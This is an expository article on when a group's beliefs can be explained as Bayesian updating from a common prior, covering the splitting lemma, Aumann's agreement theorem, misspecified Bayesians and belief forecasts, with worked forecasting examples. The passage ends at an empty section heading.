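# When a group's beliefs can be explained as Bayesian updating from a common prior

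## What does it mean to explain a group's beliefs by a common prior?

A group of people has a common prior when a single probability distribution, updated by Bayes' rule on each person's evidence, accounts for what every one of them believes. Their beliefs may still differ, sometimes widely, but only because they have seen different evidence, so any two people with the same evidence would hold the same beliefs.

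Researchers in economic theory, statistics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) study when a group's beliefs can be explained by a common prior. The question also arises in practice, for example when two geologists put the chance that a field holds oil at 70 and 20 percent. An outsider who has never seen their survey data can still ask whether any data could have led two people with the same prior to those two figures.

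### Two forecasters

Suppose the *state* of the world is next year's demand for copper, which will be either high or low. Before seeing any evidence, two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each give both possibilities a probability of 1/2. These probabilities are each forecaster's *prior*. Each then privately receives a *signal*, a report of "high" or "low" that matches the state two times in three. Each forecaster updates on their signal, and the resulting probabilities are their *posterior*.

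Bayes' rule gives the posterior as a ratio. On top goes the probability that the state is high and the report reads "high"; underneath goes the probability that the report reads "high" at all, rightly or wrongly:

(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

By the same calculation, a "low" report lowers the probability of the high state to 1/3. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the general formula for the posterior after a favourable signal, pq / (pq + (1−p)(1−q)), where p is the prior and q is the signal's accuracy. When p is 1/2, the posterior equals q.

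Before the report arrives, Ada is equally likely to end up with a posterior of 2/3 or 1/3. Her expected posterior is therefore 1/2, the same as her prior. This equality is the *martingale condition*, which economists also call Bayes plausibility. Liang explains it by asking why, if you expect to change your mind when you know more, you haven't done so already.

To describe the two forecasters together, we must also specify how their reports are related. Suppose the reports come from separate offices whose errors are independent given the state. If the state is high, both reports are "high" with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The prior probability of a high state is 1/2, so the probability that the state is high and both reports are "high" is 1/2 × 4/9 = 4/18. The other cells are calculated in the same way.

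| Ada's report, Ben's report | State high | State low | Either state | Posteriors (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 4/18 | 1/18 | 5/18 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| high, low | 2/18 | 2/18 | 4/18 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| low, high | 2/18 | 2/18 | 4/18 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| low, low | 1/18 | 4/18 | 5/18 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The columns for the two states make up an *information structure*, a joint probability distribution over the state and everyone's signals. The last two columns give the *joint distribution of posteriors*, which is how often each combination of beliefs occurs. If Ada and Ben had both read the same report, each would still hold a belief of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, but they would never disagree.

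### Three claims inside "common prior"

A *common prior* is a single probability distribution from which every person's posterior follows by Bayes' rule. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) first has each person start from some prior and condition it on what they learn. It then defines a common prior as the special case in which all these priors are identical. For Ada and Ben, the common prior is the whole table, which covers the reports as well as the state, and not just the figure of 1/2.

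That is easy to miss because "sharing a prior" often refers to three claims at once, and some of them can be true when others are false. The claims are that people share a prior over the state, that they share a model of how signals arise, and that this model is true.

Suppose Ada and Ben both start with probability 1/2 that the state is high, and both read the same report, "high". Ada thinks such reports are right two times in three, while Ben thinks the author chooses what to report by tossing a coin. Ada moves to 2/3 and Ben stays at 1/2, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They share only a prior over the state. In one of Liang's exercises, two people share a prior for an unknown quantity and see the same measurement of it, but one of them thinks the instrument reads too high by a fixed amount, so each regards the other as distorting the number. A common prior in the full sense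 rules out such disagreements about how the evidence relates to the state. *The Complexity of Agreement* points out that such a prior would fix common probabilities even for the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence and the possible ways of weighing evidence.

People can also agree on a model of the signals and all be wrong. Suppose a large crowd starts by giving the high state a probability of 1/2 and believes that each report is right two times in three, but the reports actually read "high" four times in five whatever the state. If everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly, four fifths of the crowd end at 2/3 and one fifth at 1/3, for an average of 0.6, whereas the expected average under their model is 1/2. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, calls these people *misspecified* Bayesians, meaning that they apply Bayes' rule to a model of their signals that may be false. People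 whose model is true are *correctly specified*.

Papers differ in which of these assumptions they keep. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) keeps them all. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives everybody the same prior and the same model but lets the model be false. The resulting condition is less strict than those in earlier work, and Molavi attributes the difference to what the earlier work assumed about people's models. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) lets people with different beliefs have different priors, but gives them all the same information structure. Some choice of priors then fits any set of beliefs, so an observer has something to test only if the prior must be common.

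### What the observer has to go on

The observer sees the group's beliefs but not the signals, and has to determine whether *some* information structure could have produced those beliefs. Arieli and colleagues call a joint distribution of posteriors *feasible* when some information structure with a common prior produces it.

For one person, it can be quite easy to find evidence that would explain the beliefs, as in an exercise from Liang. A forecaster starts with a probability of 1/3 for the high state, and afterwards holds 0 a third of the time and 1/2 the other two thirds. Suppose the forecaster always hears "perhaps" when the state is high, and is equally likely to hear "perhaps" or "no" when it is low. Then "no" comes up with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and rules out the high state. "Perhaps" comes up the rest of the time and is equally likely to come from either state, so it leads to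 1/2.

The forecaster need not really have heard those words. An explanation of this kind is a model that fits the beliefs, and the true history may be quite different. If Ada's belief is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/2 because Ben distrusts a report they both read, an observer who sees only the two numbers could equally well suppose that Ben never got a report. Because the observer may assume any information that fits, a common prior is easier to defend than one might expect. A failure is also more informative, since it means that no evidence of any kind could have led the group from a common prior to these beliefs. An observer cannot try the infinitely many information structures one by one, which is why it is useful to have conditions that can be checked on the beliefs themselves.

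Which condition applies depends on what the observer has recorded. Here is how Ada and Ben would look to six observers with different records, first when they read reports from separate offices and then when they both read the same report.

| What the observer sees | Separate reports | One shared report |
|---|---|---|
| The prior and the spread of posteriors | 1/2 at first; then 2/3 and 1/3 equally often | The same |
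| Who holds which posterior together with whom | Both at 2/3: 5/18. Only Ada: 4/18. Only Ben: 4/18. Neither: 5/18 | Both at 2/3: 1/2. Neither: 1/2 |
| Head counts only | Two people at 2/3: 5/18. One: 8/18. None: 5/18 | Two: 1/2. None: 1/2 |
| One snapshot | For example, one person at 2/3 and one at 1/3, on a single day | For example, both at 2/3, on a single day |
| Beliefs with outcomes | When both are at 2/3, the state is high 4 times in 5 | When both are at 2/3, the state is high 2 times in 3 |
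| Beliefs about beliefs | Ada, at 2/3, gives probability 5/9 to Ben's being there too | Ada is certain that Ben is there too |

An observer who knows only the prior and the distribution of posteriors cannot tell the two situations apart. Molavi's observer is in this position, watching a large crowd whose members start out alike and receive independent signals. The observer knows everyone's beliefs before and after the evidence, but not how they had planned to respond to it.

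*A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) examines the difference between knowing who believes what and knowing only how many people believe it. An opinion poll, for example, may record that 40 percent of respondents hold some view in both March and June without showing whether they are the same people. A snapshot, which is a single poll with no record of how often its result would recur, provides even less information.

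Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a 30 percent chance occur 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ada and Ben are each well calibrated in both columns of the table, but their joint record differs between the columns because two separate reports are stronger evidence than one report that both have read.

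The observer has the most information when the record includes people's beliefs about each other's beliefs, though this changes the question somewhat. Arieli and colleagues study an observer who knows only what each person believes about the state. They distinguish this from an older problem that specifies, for every signal, a person's probabilities over everyone else's signals too. From those probabilities, the observer can work out what Ada thinks Ben thinks, what she thinks he thinks she thinks, and so on. A related kind of record contains people's forecasts of their own later beliefs. According to the survey of earlier work in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), Bohren and Hauser used such forecasts in 2023 to ask when a person's updating fits a possibly false model.

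### Common knowledge and mean-preserving spreads

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing it, as an example from Liang shows. Somebody draws one of four balls, numbered 1 to 4, and Ada and Ben want to know whether it is 1 or 4. Ada learns only whether the ball is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Ben learns only whether it is number 4. The ball is number 2, so Ada, left with 1 and 2, puts the probability at 1/2, and Ben, left with 1, 2 and 3, puts it at 1/3.

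Each can work out the other's probability. Ada knows that Ben has not seen a 4, so he must be at 1/3. Ben knows that Ada is at 1/2, because either pair contains exactly one end number. But Ben thinks the ball may be number 3. If it is, Ada has seen the upper pair and cannot tell whether Ben is at 1/3 or has seen the 4 and is certain. So Ben does not know that Ada knows his probability, and their probabilities are not common knowledge.

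If Ben now announces his 1/3, everyone can rule out number 4. Ada still says 1/2, which she would not say if the ball were number 3, so Ben moves to 1/2 as well. By Aumann's agreement theorem, people with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors once those posteriors are common knowledge. Ada and Ben can therefore disagree before the announcement but not after the exchange.

A *mean-preserving spread* is a distribution obtained from another by adding noise that leaves the average unchanged. More evidence spreads out beliefs in this way. In the copper forecast, Ada might see Ben's separate report after her own. If hers read "high", her posterior is 2/3. Ben's report will agree with hers with probability 5/9 and raise her posterior to 4/5, or contradict hers with probability 4/9 and return her posterior to 1/2. The average of these is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, which was her posterior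 before seeing his report. By symmetry, the average is also unchanged if her own report read "low". Her posteriors after two reports (4/5, 1/2 and 1/5) are thus a mean-preserving spread of her posteriors after one (2/3 and 1/3).

### Who asked the question

Statisticians came to this question through the problem of expert advice. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, in *Management Science*, starts from a decision maker who knows little about some quantity, consults several experts and must combine the probability distributions they supply. There were many formulas for doing this. In *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) required a formula at least to cohere with some joint distribution for the experts' opinions, and they examined several ways of averaging probabilities by that standard. This requires knowing which joint distributions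 of opinions are possible, and the paper's answer for two experts was something of a by-product.

Game theorists had a different worry, which was that a player may be unsure what the others know, unsure what they think about that, and so on without end. *Data as Commodity* (2025) describes the solution John Harsanyi proposed in the late 1960s. The modeler lists a finite set of "types" for each player and puts one common prior over all combinations of types, and each player conditions on his or her own type. Every level of the players' beliefs about one another then follows from a single distribution. Such a list of each person's possible beliefs about the state and about the others' beliefs is called a *type space*. Harsanyi's method requires what *Data as Commodity* calls "consistency", meaning that beliefs may differ because people have different information, but never because they have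 different models of the world. In 1976 Robert Aumann showed with his agreement theorem how restrictive this requirement could be. Morris nonetheless wrote in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that the vast majority of economic work on differing information relied on common priors, openly or tacitly. Whether rational people ought to share a prior remains in dispute.

Economists who study behaviour have used this question to test whether people think as Bayesians. If they do, some patterns of belief should not occur, and Molavi tries to identify them. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) study how a person's beliefs change over time, and base statistical tests on the idea that a Bayesian whose beliefs keep moving should, on average, become more certain.

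For a long time these lines of work had little to do with one another. In 2020, Arieli and colleagues studied the case of two people and found that the 1995 condition for experts was equivalent to a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem. They remarked that economic theorists seemed to know little of the statisticians' paper. They had learned of that literature from the mathematician Jim Pitman.

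## What can be ruled out when people may misunderstand their evidence?

Suppose an observer knows that everyone in a large crowd began by giving the high state a probability of 1/2. After each person receives a signal, a quarter of the crowd puts that probability at 0.8, and the rest are certain that the state is high. Everyone's belief has risen, and the average has gone from 0.5 to 0.95. Molavi, who gives this example, asks whether all of these people could have applied Bayes' rule correctly, even though the change looks like wishful thinking.

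What can be ruled out depends on how wrong people are allowed to be about their signals. A strict observer requires that people expected each signal as often as it actually arrived. A more lenient observer lets them be wrong about the frequencies, as long as they expected only signals that sometimes arrive. The most lenient observer also lets them expect signals that never arrive, and only this observer can explain Molavi's crowd.

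### When people expect the right frequencies

If people expect each signal exactly as often as it arrives, the martingale condition must hold, so the crowd's average posterior must equal its prior. Let p(x) be the prior probability of state x, and suppose that a share w_k of the crowd receives signal k and moves to the posterior q_k(x). Someone who expects signal k with probability w_k gives a probability of w_k q_k(x) to the state being x and the signal being k. Adding these up over all signals gives the probability of x before any signal arrives:

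p(x) = w_1 q_1(x) + w_2 q_2(x) + …

Economists call the converse the *splitting lemma*. Whenever a set of posteriors averages to the prior, there are signals that produce it, and the proof is a recipe for making them. When the state is x, send signal k with probability

w_k q_k(x) / p(x).

For each state these probabilities add up to 1, because the terms w_k q_k(x) add up to p(x). Multiplying by p(x) and adding over the states gives the overall probability of signal k, which is w_k, the share that the observer recorded. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as w_k q_k(x) / w_k, which is q_k(x), as required.

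Liang's forecaster moved from 1/3 to either 0 or 1/2. Under the recipe, the probability of "perhaps" is (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/3) = 1 in the high state and (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/2 in the low state, as in the exercise.

Molavi credits Aumann and Maschler (1995) and Kamenica and Gentzkow with showing that Bayes' rule requires only this condition, and adds that the result holds only for people who are right about the frequencies. For a crowd observed in a single realised state, being right about the frequencies is a stricter requirement than having a true model, because if the state is high, reports that are right two times in three will read "high" two times in three, not half the time.

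Forecasters often report a single expected figure instead of a full distribution. The average of their forecasts can then equal the prior expectation even when no signal could have produced those forecasts. Suppose copper demand will be 20, 25 or 30 million tonnes, each with probability 1/3, and that afterwards half the crowd expects 21 million and half expects 29 million. The average is 25 million, which matches the prior expectation, but no signal could have produced these forecasts. Among signals that arrive half the time, the one that lowers expectations most always arrives when demand is 20 million and arrives half the time when demand is 25 million. Someone who receives it expects 21⅔ million. Expectations of 22 and 28 million are possible, and would result if the office sent this signal and its opposite but swapped the two by mistake one time in twenty.

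*Not Strassen's Theorem* (Sinander, 2026) states the general condition precisely and proves it in full. Some signal produces a given distribution of expected values exactly when that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, meaning that the prior is a mean-preserving spread of it. One can check this by plotting, for each distribution, the probability of a value at or below each point. Up to any point, the area under the curve for the expected values must be no larger than the area under the prior's curve, and the two areas must be equal over the whole range. The crowd at 21 and 29 fails this condition because its area up to 25 is 4 × 1/2 = 2, while the area for demand is 5 × 1/3 = 5/3.

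Sinander also states an assumption that economists usually leave implicit, that the probability space is "rich", meaning it contains a uniformly distributed random number independent of the state. The example needs this because the pessimistic signal has to arrive half the time when demand is 25. If demand were the only uncertain thing in the model, every signal would be a function of demand, so the same signal would arrive every time demand was 25. The requirement is mild, because a modeler can always add such a random number. The splitting lemma relies on it too, since its signals are drawn at random in each state.

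Sinander argues against crediting the condition to Strassen's 1965 theorem. The theorem fixes only the distribution of the uncertain quantity, so both the quantity and the signal can be chosen, whereas in an economic problem the quantity itself is already given.

### When people expect the wrong frequencies

The martingale condition is too strict for people with a false model. An example is the crowd that trusted reports that were "high" four times in five regardless of the state. Everyone in it started at 1/2 and applied Bayes' rule, but their average posterior was 0.6.

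To allow for such crowds, the observer can let people expect any frequencies of signals, provided that they give a positive probability to every signal that arrives and to no others. The prior must then be a weighted average of the posteriors for *some* set of positive weights, which need not be the observed shares. This condition goes back to *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016). Geometrically, the prior must lie in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors. For a finite number of posteriors, the convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, and its relative interior is the set of those that give every posterior positive weight. If the prior is in the relative interior, the observer can use the splitting lemma to build a model of the signals from the weights.

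With two states, the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless everyone's posterior equals the prior. The crowd with an average of 0.6 meets this condition, since 1/2 lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Molavi's crowd does not, because no weighted average of its posteriors, 0.8 and 1, can be as low as 1/2.

Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, extend this result to more general signals and note that the condition is more restrictive when there are more states than signals. Suppose people start by giving falling, steady and rising demand 1/3 each. Some move to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the others to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). For each state taken alone, the prior lies between the two posteriors. But for the weighted average of the posteriors to equal the prior, the first group would need a weight of 7/12 for falling demand and 2/3 for steady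 demand. No single weight works for both, so the observer can rule out Bayesian updating from this prior.

Bohren and Hauser find that many of the biased ways of updating in the behavioural literature meet this condition. Partisan bias, which they model by raising the correct posterior to a power, sometimes fails it. Suppose Ada wants demand to be high and replaces each correct posterior with its square root. The correct posterior after her report is 2/3 or 1/3, but hers is 0.82 or 0.58. Both are above her prior of 1/2, so the condition fails. With a milder bias, a power of 0.8, her posterior is 0.72 or 0.42, and the condition holds. An observer could then attribute her beliefs to an honest mistake about how the office produces its reports.

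Distrust can make people wrong about how often each report appears. Suppose the office truthfully tells Ada that its reports are right two times in three, but she thinks there is an even chance that it prints "high" whatever the state. She then gives a "high" report a probability of 5/6 in the high state and 2/3 in the low state, so seeing one raises her probability of the high state only from 1/2 to 5/9. She thinks a "low" report could only come from an honest office, so seeing one lowers her probability to 1/3. The reports are actually "high" half the time, so her average posterior is 4/9, which is 1/18 below her prior.

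*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* shows that, when there are two signals, this drift is the product of three numbers: the weight the person puts on the suspected source, one signal's true frequency minus its frequency under that source, and the posterior after that signal minus the posterior after the other. For Ada this is 1/2 × (1/2 − 1) × (5/9 − 1/3) = −1/18. Distrust does not always show up in the average, because there is no drift if the suspected source would send each signal as often as the real one does.

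Distrust does show up in another way, which *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* uses as its definition. Suppose the office announces that it will print only one in ten of its "high" reports, chosen at random, and leave the page blank for the rest. If Ada trusted the office, a "high" report would still move her to 2/3, because the factor of ten cancels in Bayes' rule. If she still thinks there is an even chance that the office always prints "high", the same report moves her only to 0.51, because it is now much more likely to have come from a dishonest office.

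Subjects in laboratory experiments may also doubt or misread what the experimenter tells them. Shmaya and Yariv point out that laboratory data therefore test a theory of updating together with the subjects' own conjectures about the design. If those conjectures are unrestricted, any behaviour fits standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or a stubborn refusal to change beliefs. The test becomes informative when the protocol limits what subjects can reasonably suppose. Shmaya and Yariv suggest that experimenters can do this by generating the information during the experiment.

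### When people expect a signal that never arrives

Molavi removes the remaining limit on what people may expect. The people with posteriors of 0.8 and 1 could have expected that bad news might come and lower their beliefs. If it never came, the observer would see only posteriors above the prior.

Write a(x) for the average posterior probability of state x. Molavi's theorem is that a prior and a distribution of posteriors are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if some constant c satisfies

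a(x) ≤ c p(x) for every state x.

With infinitely many states, the inequality must hold for every event, with the same c throughout. Mathematicians call this property *uniform absolute continuity*.

The inequality is necessary because the theorem assumes a limit on how much people underrate real signals. For some c, no signal arrives more than c times as often as they expected. If they expected signal k with probability v_k, then w_k ≤ c v_k. The average posterior is the sum of the terms w_k q_k(x), so it is at most c times the sum of the terms v_k q_k(x). That second sum cannot exceed p(x), because it counts only part of the probability that people gave to state x.

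To prove the other direction, Molavi constructs a model that fits. The constant c cannot be below 1, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If c is exactly 1, the average posterior equals the prior and the splitting lemma applies. If c is larger than 1, let people expect each real signal with probability w_k / c, and let them expect one further signal, which never arrives, with the remaining probability 1 − 1/c. This missing signal would have moved them to the posterior

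m(x) = (c p(x) − a(x)) / (c − 1).

These are genuine probabilities. None is negative, because a(x) ≤ c p(x), and they add up to (c − 1) / (c − 1) = 1. The posterior that people expect on average is

a(x)/c + (1 − 1/c) m(x) = a(x)/c + (c p(x) − a(x))/c = p(x).

The missing signal offsets any difference between the average posterior and the prior, so the expected posterior equals the prior. By the splitting lemma, there are then signals that produce these posteriors.

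In the example, the prior is (0.5, 0.5) for the high and low states, and the average posterior is (0.95, 0.05). Any c of at least 1.9 works. With c = 2, the missing signal leads to a posterior of 0.05 for the high state, and the crowd's model of its signals looks like this.

| Signal | Probability with high state | Probability with low state | Expected frequency | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
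| Leads to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Leads to 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Missing, would lead to 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each state has a total probability of 0.5, which matches the prior. The real signals lead to the right posteriors, since 0.1 / 0.125 = 0.8 and 0.375 / 0.375 = 1.

The 2024 version of Molavi's paper has a different table, with probabilities of (0.25, 0.0625) for the signal leading to 0.8, (0.25, 0) for the signal leading to 1, and (0, 0.4375) for the missing signal. This table is also a valid solution, but it does not follow from the formula in the proof. The formula keeps the two real signals in their observed ratio of one to three, but in this table people expect the signal leading to 0.8 more often than the signal leading to 1.

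In every solution, each person must have given a probability of at least 3/8 to receiving a signal that nobody got. Every signal that someone actually received leaves people with a probability of at least 0.8 for the high state, so if they expected these signals with total probability v, their prior for the high state had to be at least 0.8v. The prior was 0.5, so v is at most 5/8. The explanation thus requires people to have been badly surprised, and they could have said beforehand what they were expecting.

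If there are finitely many states and the prior gives each a positive probability, the theorem rules out nothing. Suppose the least likely state has a prior probability of 1/100. No average posterior can exceed 1, so c = 100 satisfies the inequality whatever people end up believing. Even Ada's square roots have a Bayesian explanation. The observer can reject Bayes' rule only if someone comes to believe in a state that the prior gave zero probability. Molavi concludes that almost any way of updating looks, to an outside observer, like Bayesian updating on a false model of the signals.

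Molavi's observer sees beliefs without error, so poor data does not explain this result. The observer can also rule out more because everyone is assumed to start with the same prior and respond to signals in the same way. Dropping these assumptions would only allow more beliefs to be explained.

### Quantities with no upper limit

In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, the version of 2025, Molavi restates the condition by saying that the prior contains a *grain* of the average posterior. This means that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. In the example,

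(0.5, 0.5) = 1/2 × (0.95, 0.05) + 1/2 × (0.05, 0.95).

The weight on the average posterior is 1/c, and the other distribution is the one that the missing signal would have led to.

A grain can be hard to find when the unknown quantity has no upper limit. Suppose that the prior for the growth of copper demand, in percentage points above its trend, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average posterior is also normal with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 2. At growth x, the density of the average posterior divided by that of the prior is

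½ exp(3x²/8).

This is 1/2 at zero growth, about 2 at two points, about 200 at four points and about 365,000 at six. No constant c is large enough for every x, so the prior contains no grain of this average posterior, however small.

Bayes' rule cannot explain a crowd in which everyone holds this same wide posterior. The signals that led to it must have had some probability v beforehand, and evidence with probability v can multiply the probability of an event by at most 1/v. Here the required factor grows without limit.

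Bayes' rule may explain the same average posterior if each person's own posterior is narrow. Suppose everyone starts with a standard normal prior about growth and measures it with an instrument whose error they believe is normal with standard deviation 1. Someone who reads s then has a normal posterior with mean s/2 and variance 1/2. Before measuring, people expect readings to have a variance of 2. If the instrument is much worse than they think and the readings have a variance of 14, the means of their posteriors have a variance of 14/4 = 3.5. The average posterior then has a variance of 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, or a standard deviation of 2. This is the same average posterior that contained no grain, although everyone has followed Bayes' rule.

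The 2024 theorem excludes this case because the most extreme readings arrive more often than people expected by an unbounded factor. In the 2025 version, a Bayesian explanation exists if the prior contains a grain of the average posterior, and a variant of this condition based on partitions is both necessary and sufficient. The instrument example shows why dividing a crowd into groups helps. Suppose people are grouped by their readings, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. Each group's average posterior has thinner tails than the prior, so the prior contains a grain of it. These grains get smaller as the readings get more extreme, so the prior contains no grain of the whole crowd's average. An observer can still explain the beliefs by supposing that people thought extreme readings were extraordinarily rare.

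People still cannot end up with heavier tails than they started with, meaning the ratio of posterior to prior cannot grow without limit. A shift in the mean can violate this even if the distribution gets no wider. If everyone moves from mean 0 to mean 1 and keeps a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is exp(x − 1/2), which grows without limit. But if growth cannot be more than ten points above or below trend, the ratio never exceeds about 13,000, and the same shift has a Bayesian explanation. Rejecting Bayes' rule therefore depends on what people believe about growth so extreme that no survey is likely to ask about it.

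In a later wording of the abstract, Molavi describes "essentially no restrictions" when the range is bounded and includes its endpoints, and the prior covers all of it. The word "essentially" matters in extreme cases. If people start with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and all become certain that the answer is exactly 0.3, they have given probability 1 to something that had prior probability 0.

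### Asking people what they expect to believe

One could object that the missing signal gives the observer too much freedom. Molavi defends this freedom by citing Savage's idea that probabilities are purely subjective, so people's rationality depends on how they update, not on what they believed about their signals. Bohren and Hauser exclude such signals, which they call "fake signals", but describe this restriction as mainly technical.

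In practice the restriction would not help an observer much. If one person in a million in Molavi's crowd received the bad news and moved to 0.05, the prior would lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, and the crowd would satisfy Shmaya and Yariv's condition. An observer using an ordinary poll could not distinguish that crowd from one where nobody received the bad news.

A better remedy is to collect more data. Bohren and Hauser suppose that the observer also knows each person's *belief forecast*, the probability the person gives beforehand to ending up with each possible posterior. They prove that a forecast fits some model of the signals exactly when it averages to the prior. So even if people may misunderstand their signals, the observer can rule out Bayesian updating for anyone who expects their belief to rise or fall on average.

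If the forecast averages to the prior and contains exactly the posteriors that can really occur, then a single model fits both the forecast and the way the person updates. Suppose someone expects to end at posterior q_k with probability f_k. In state x, that person must believe that the signal leading to q_k arrives with probability

f_k q_k(x) / p(x).

This is the construction from the splitting lemma, with the forecast in place of the observed frequencies. The model is unique, except that the separate probabilities of signals leading to the same posterior are not determined.

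Members' forecasts of their own final beliefs would settle the case of the crowd at 0.8 and 1. If they had expected to end at either 0.8 or 1, their forecasts would have averaged at least 0.8, which is impossible for a Bayesian with a prior of 1/2. If they had given a probability of 1/2 to ending at 0.05, as in the table above, their forecasts could have averaged 1/2. Molavi's observer would then accept the explanation, but Bohren and Hauser would still reject it because nobody ends at 0.05.

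A crowd's forecasts of its own beliefs also help identify its errors. In the earlier example, people trusted reports that read "high" four times in five whatever the state. They expect to end at 2/3 or 1/3 equally often, and from this the formula correctly recovers the accuracy they ascribe to a "high" report in the high state: (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Bohren and Hauser would find a *retrospective bias* here, because the crowd moves to 2/3 or 1/3 on worthless reports that should leave it at 1/2. They would also find a *prospective bias*, because the crowd expects to be at 2/3 half the time but is there four fifths of the time.

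These people could not correct the second error alone and remain Bayesians. If they expected to end at 2/3 four times in five and at 1/3 otherwise, their expected belief would be 0.6, but a Bayesian's must equal the prior of 1/2. People can foresee their own biased beliefs accurately and still count as Bayesians only if the biases cancel out on average. This can happen when someone underreacts. If Ada moves only half as far from 1/2 as she should, she ends at 7/12 or 5/12 equally often. She can know this about herself and still be a Bayesian who believes that the reports are right seven times in twelve. A partisan slant shifts the average, so people who accurately foresee its effect on their beliefs cannot count as Bayesians.

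When there are two states and only two posteriors, the prior and posteriors determine the forecast a Bayesian must make. If people start at 1/2 and end at either 0.9 or 0.4, the only forecast that averages to the prior gives 0.9 a probability of 1/5. Anyone who made a different forecast was not a Bayesian with that prior, whatever they believed about their signals. Experimenters can ask people for their forecasts. Bohren and Hauser cite a 2022 experiment whose participants interpreted their evidence correctly but underestimated how much they would learn from it.

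## When can two people's beliefs come from one prior?

From here on, people are correctly specified, and the observer knows the joint distribution of Ada's and Ben's posteriors rather than just a crowd's average. Each person's posteriors must still average to the prior, but with two people this no longer guarantees that their beliefs can come from one prior.

Suppose that half the time Ada is certain that copper demand will be low and Ben is certain that it will be high, and the other half of the time their beliefs are reversed. If we write each belief as the probability of high demand, with Ada's first, the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each occur half the time. Each person's average posterior is 1/2, so an observer who looked at only one of them could explain that person's beliefs by a prior of 1/2 and a report that is always right.

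*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2021) explains why no information structure can produce a belief of 1 for Ada and 0 for Ben at the same time. When a correctly specified Bayesian holds a belief of x, the state is high with probability x. Ada's belief of 1 therefore means the state must be high, and Ben's belief of 0 means it must be low. Both can't be true, so the pair (1, 0) has probability zero.

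### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the agreement theorem, which covers this example. If Ada and Ben have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that she gives the high state probability a and he gives it probability b, then a = b.

The proof requires a more exact description of common knowledge. We start with the signal Ada actually received and list every signal Ben could have received with it. For each of those, we list every signal Ada could have received with it, and we continue until no new signals appear. We call the resulting collection of situations C. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation in C. Ada can always tell from her signal whether C has occurred, and Ben can always tell from his.

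If Ada's posterior is common knowledge, then she holds a after every one of her signals in C. Let those signals have probabilities m_1, m_2 and so on. The probability that signal k arrives and the state is high is a × m_k. Adding these up gives

P(high and C) = a × P(C).

The same sum over Ben's signals gives P(high and C) = b × P(C). Since P(C) is positive, a = b.

Aumann published this result "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is set up. The proof seems to assume that Ada and Ben each know what kinds of signal the other might receive. Aumann argues that this doesn't limit the result, since a full description of the world already includes how each person gets information.

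The theorem establishes that an exchange of opinions must end in agreement, but not how quickly it will. In Aumann's illustration, two people start by regarding every bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they share these beliefs, both can work out that there was one head and one tail, and they move to 1/2. But if neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, a belief of 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses. Each may then give more weight to their own tosses, so they may have to keep announcing their revised beliefs until they agree.

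### From common knowledge to average beliefs

In the earlier example with four numbered balls, C contains all four balls until someone makes an announcement. Ada's belief is 1/2 whichever ball it is, while Ben's is 1/3 for three of the balls and 1 for the fourth. Ben's average belief over C is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as Ada's.

The averages always match in this way because the sum in Aumann's proof works even if a person's belief varies within C. Arieli and colleagues use this to turn the theorem into a test of the observer's record. For any set A of possible beliefs for Ada and any set B for Ben, if Ada's belief is in A exactly when Ben's is in B, her average belief on those occasions must equal his. This rules out, for example, any record in which Ada's belief is 1/5 exactly when Ben's is 2/5.

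A common prior also rules out beliefs that mirror each other. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* calls it paradoxical for one expert's probability to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 while the other's is always 1 minus the first. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, note that such mirroring is possible only if both people's probabilities are always 1/2. Otherwise, one is sometimes below 1/2 while the other is above it, and their averages on those occasions cannot match.

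Burdzy and Pitman also correct a remark in the 1995 paper that Ada's and Ben's beliefs cannot come from one prior if they are always on opposite sides of two fixed levels. Let the levels be 1/4 for Ada and 3/4 for Ben. If both start at 1/2 and never learn anything, Ada is always above her level and Ben is always below his, but their beliefs still come from one prior. The theorem after the remark includes the missing condition, that Ben must sometimes be above 3/4.

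### When common knowledge is incomplete

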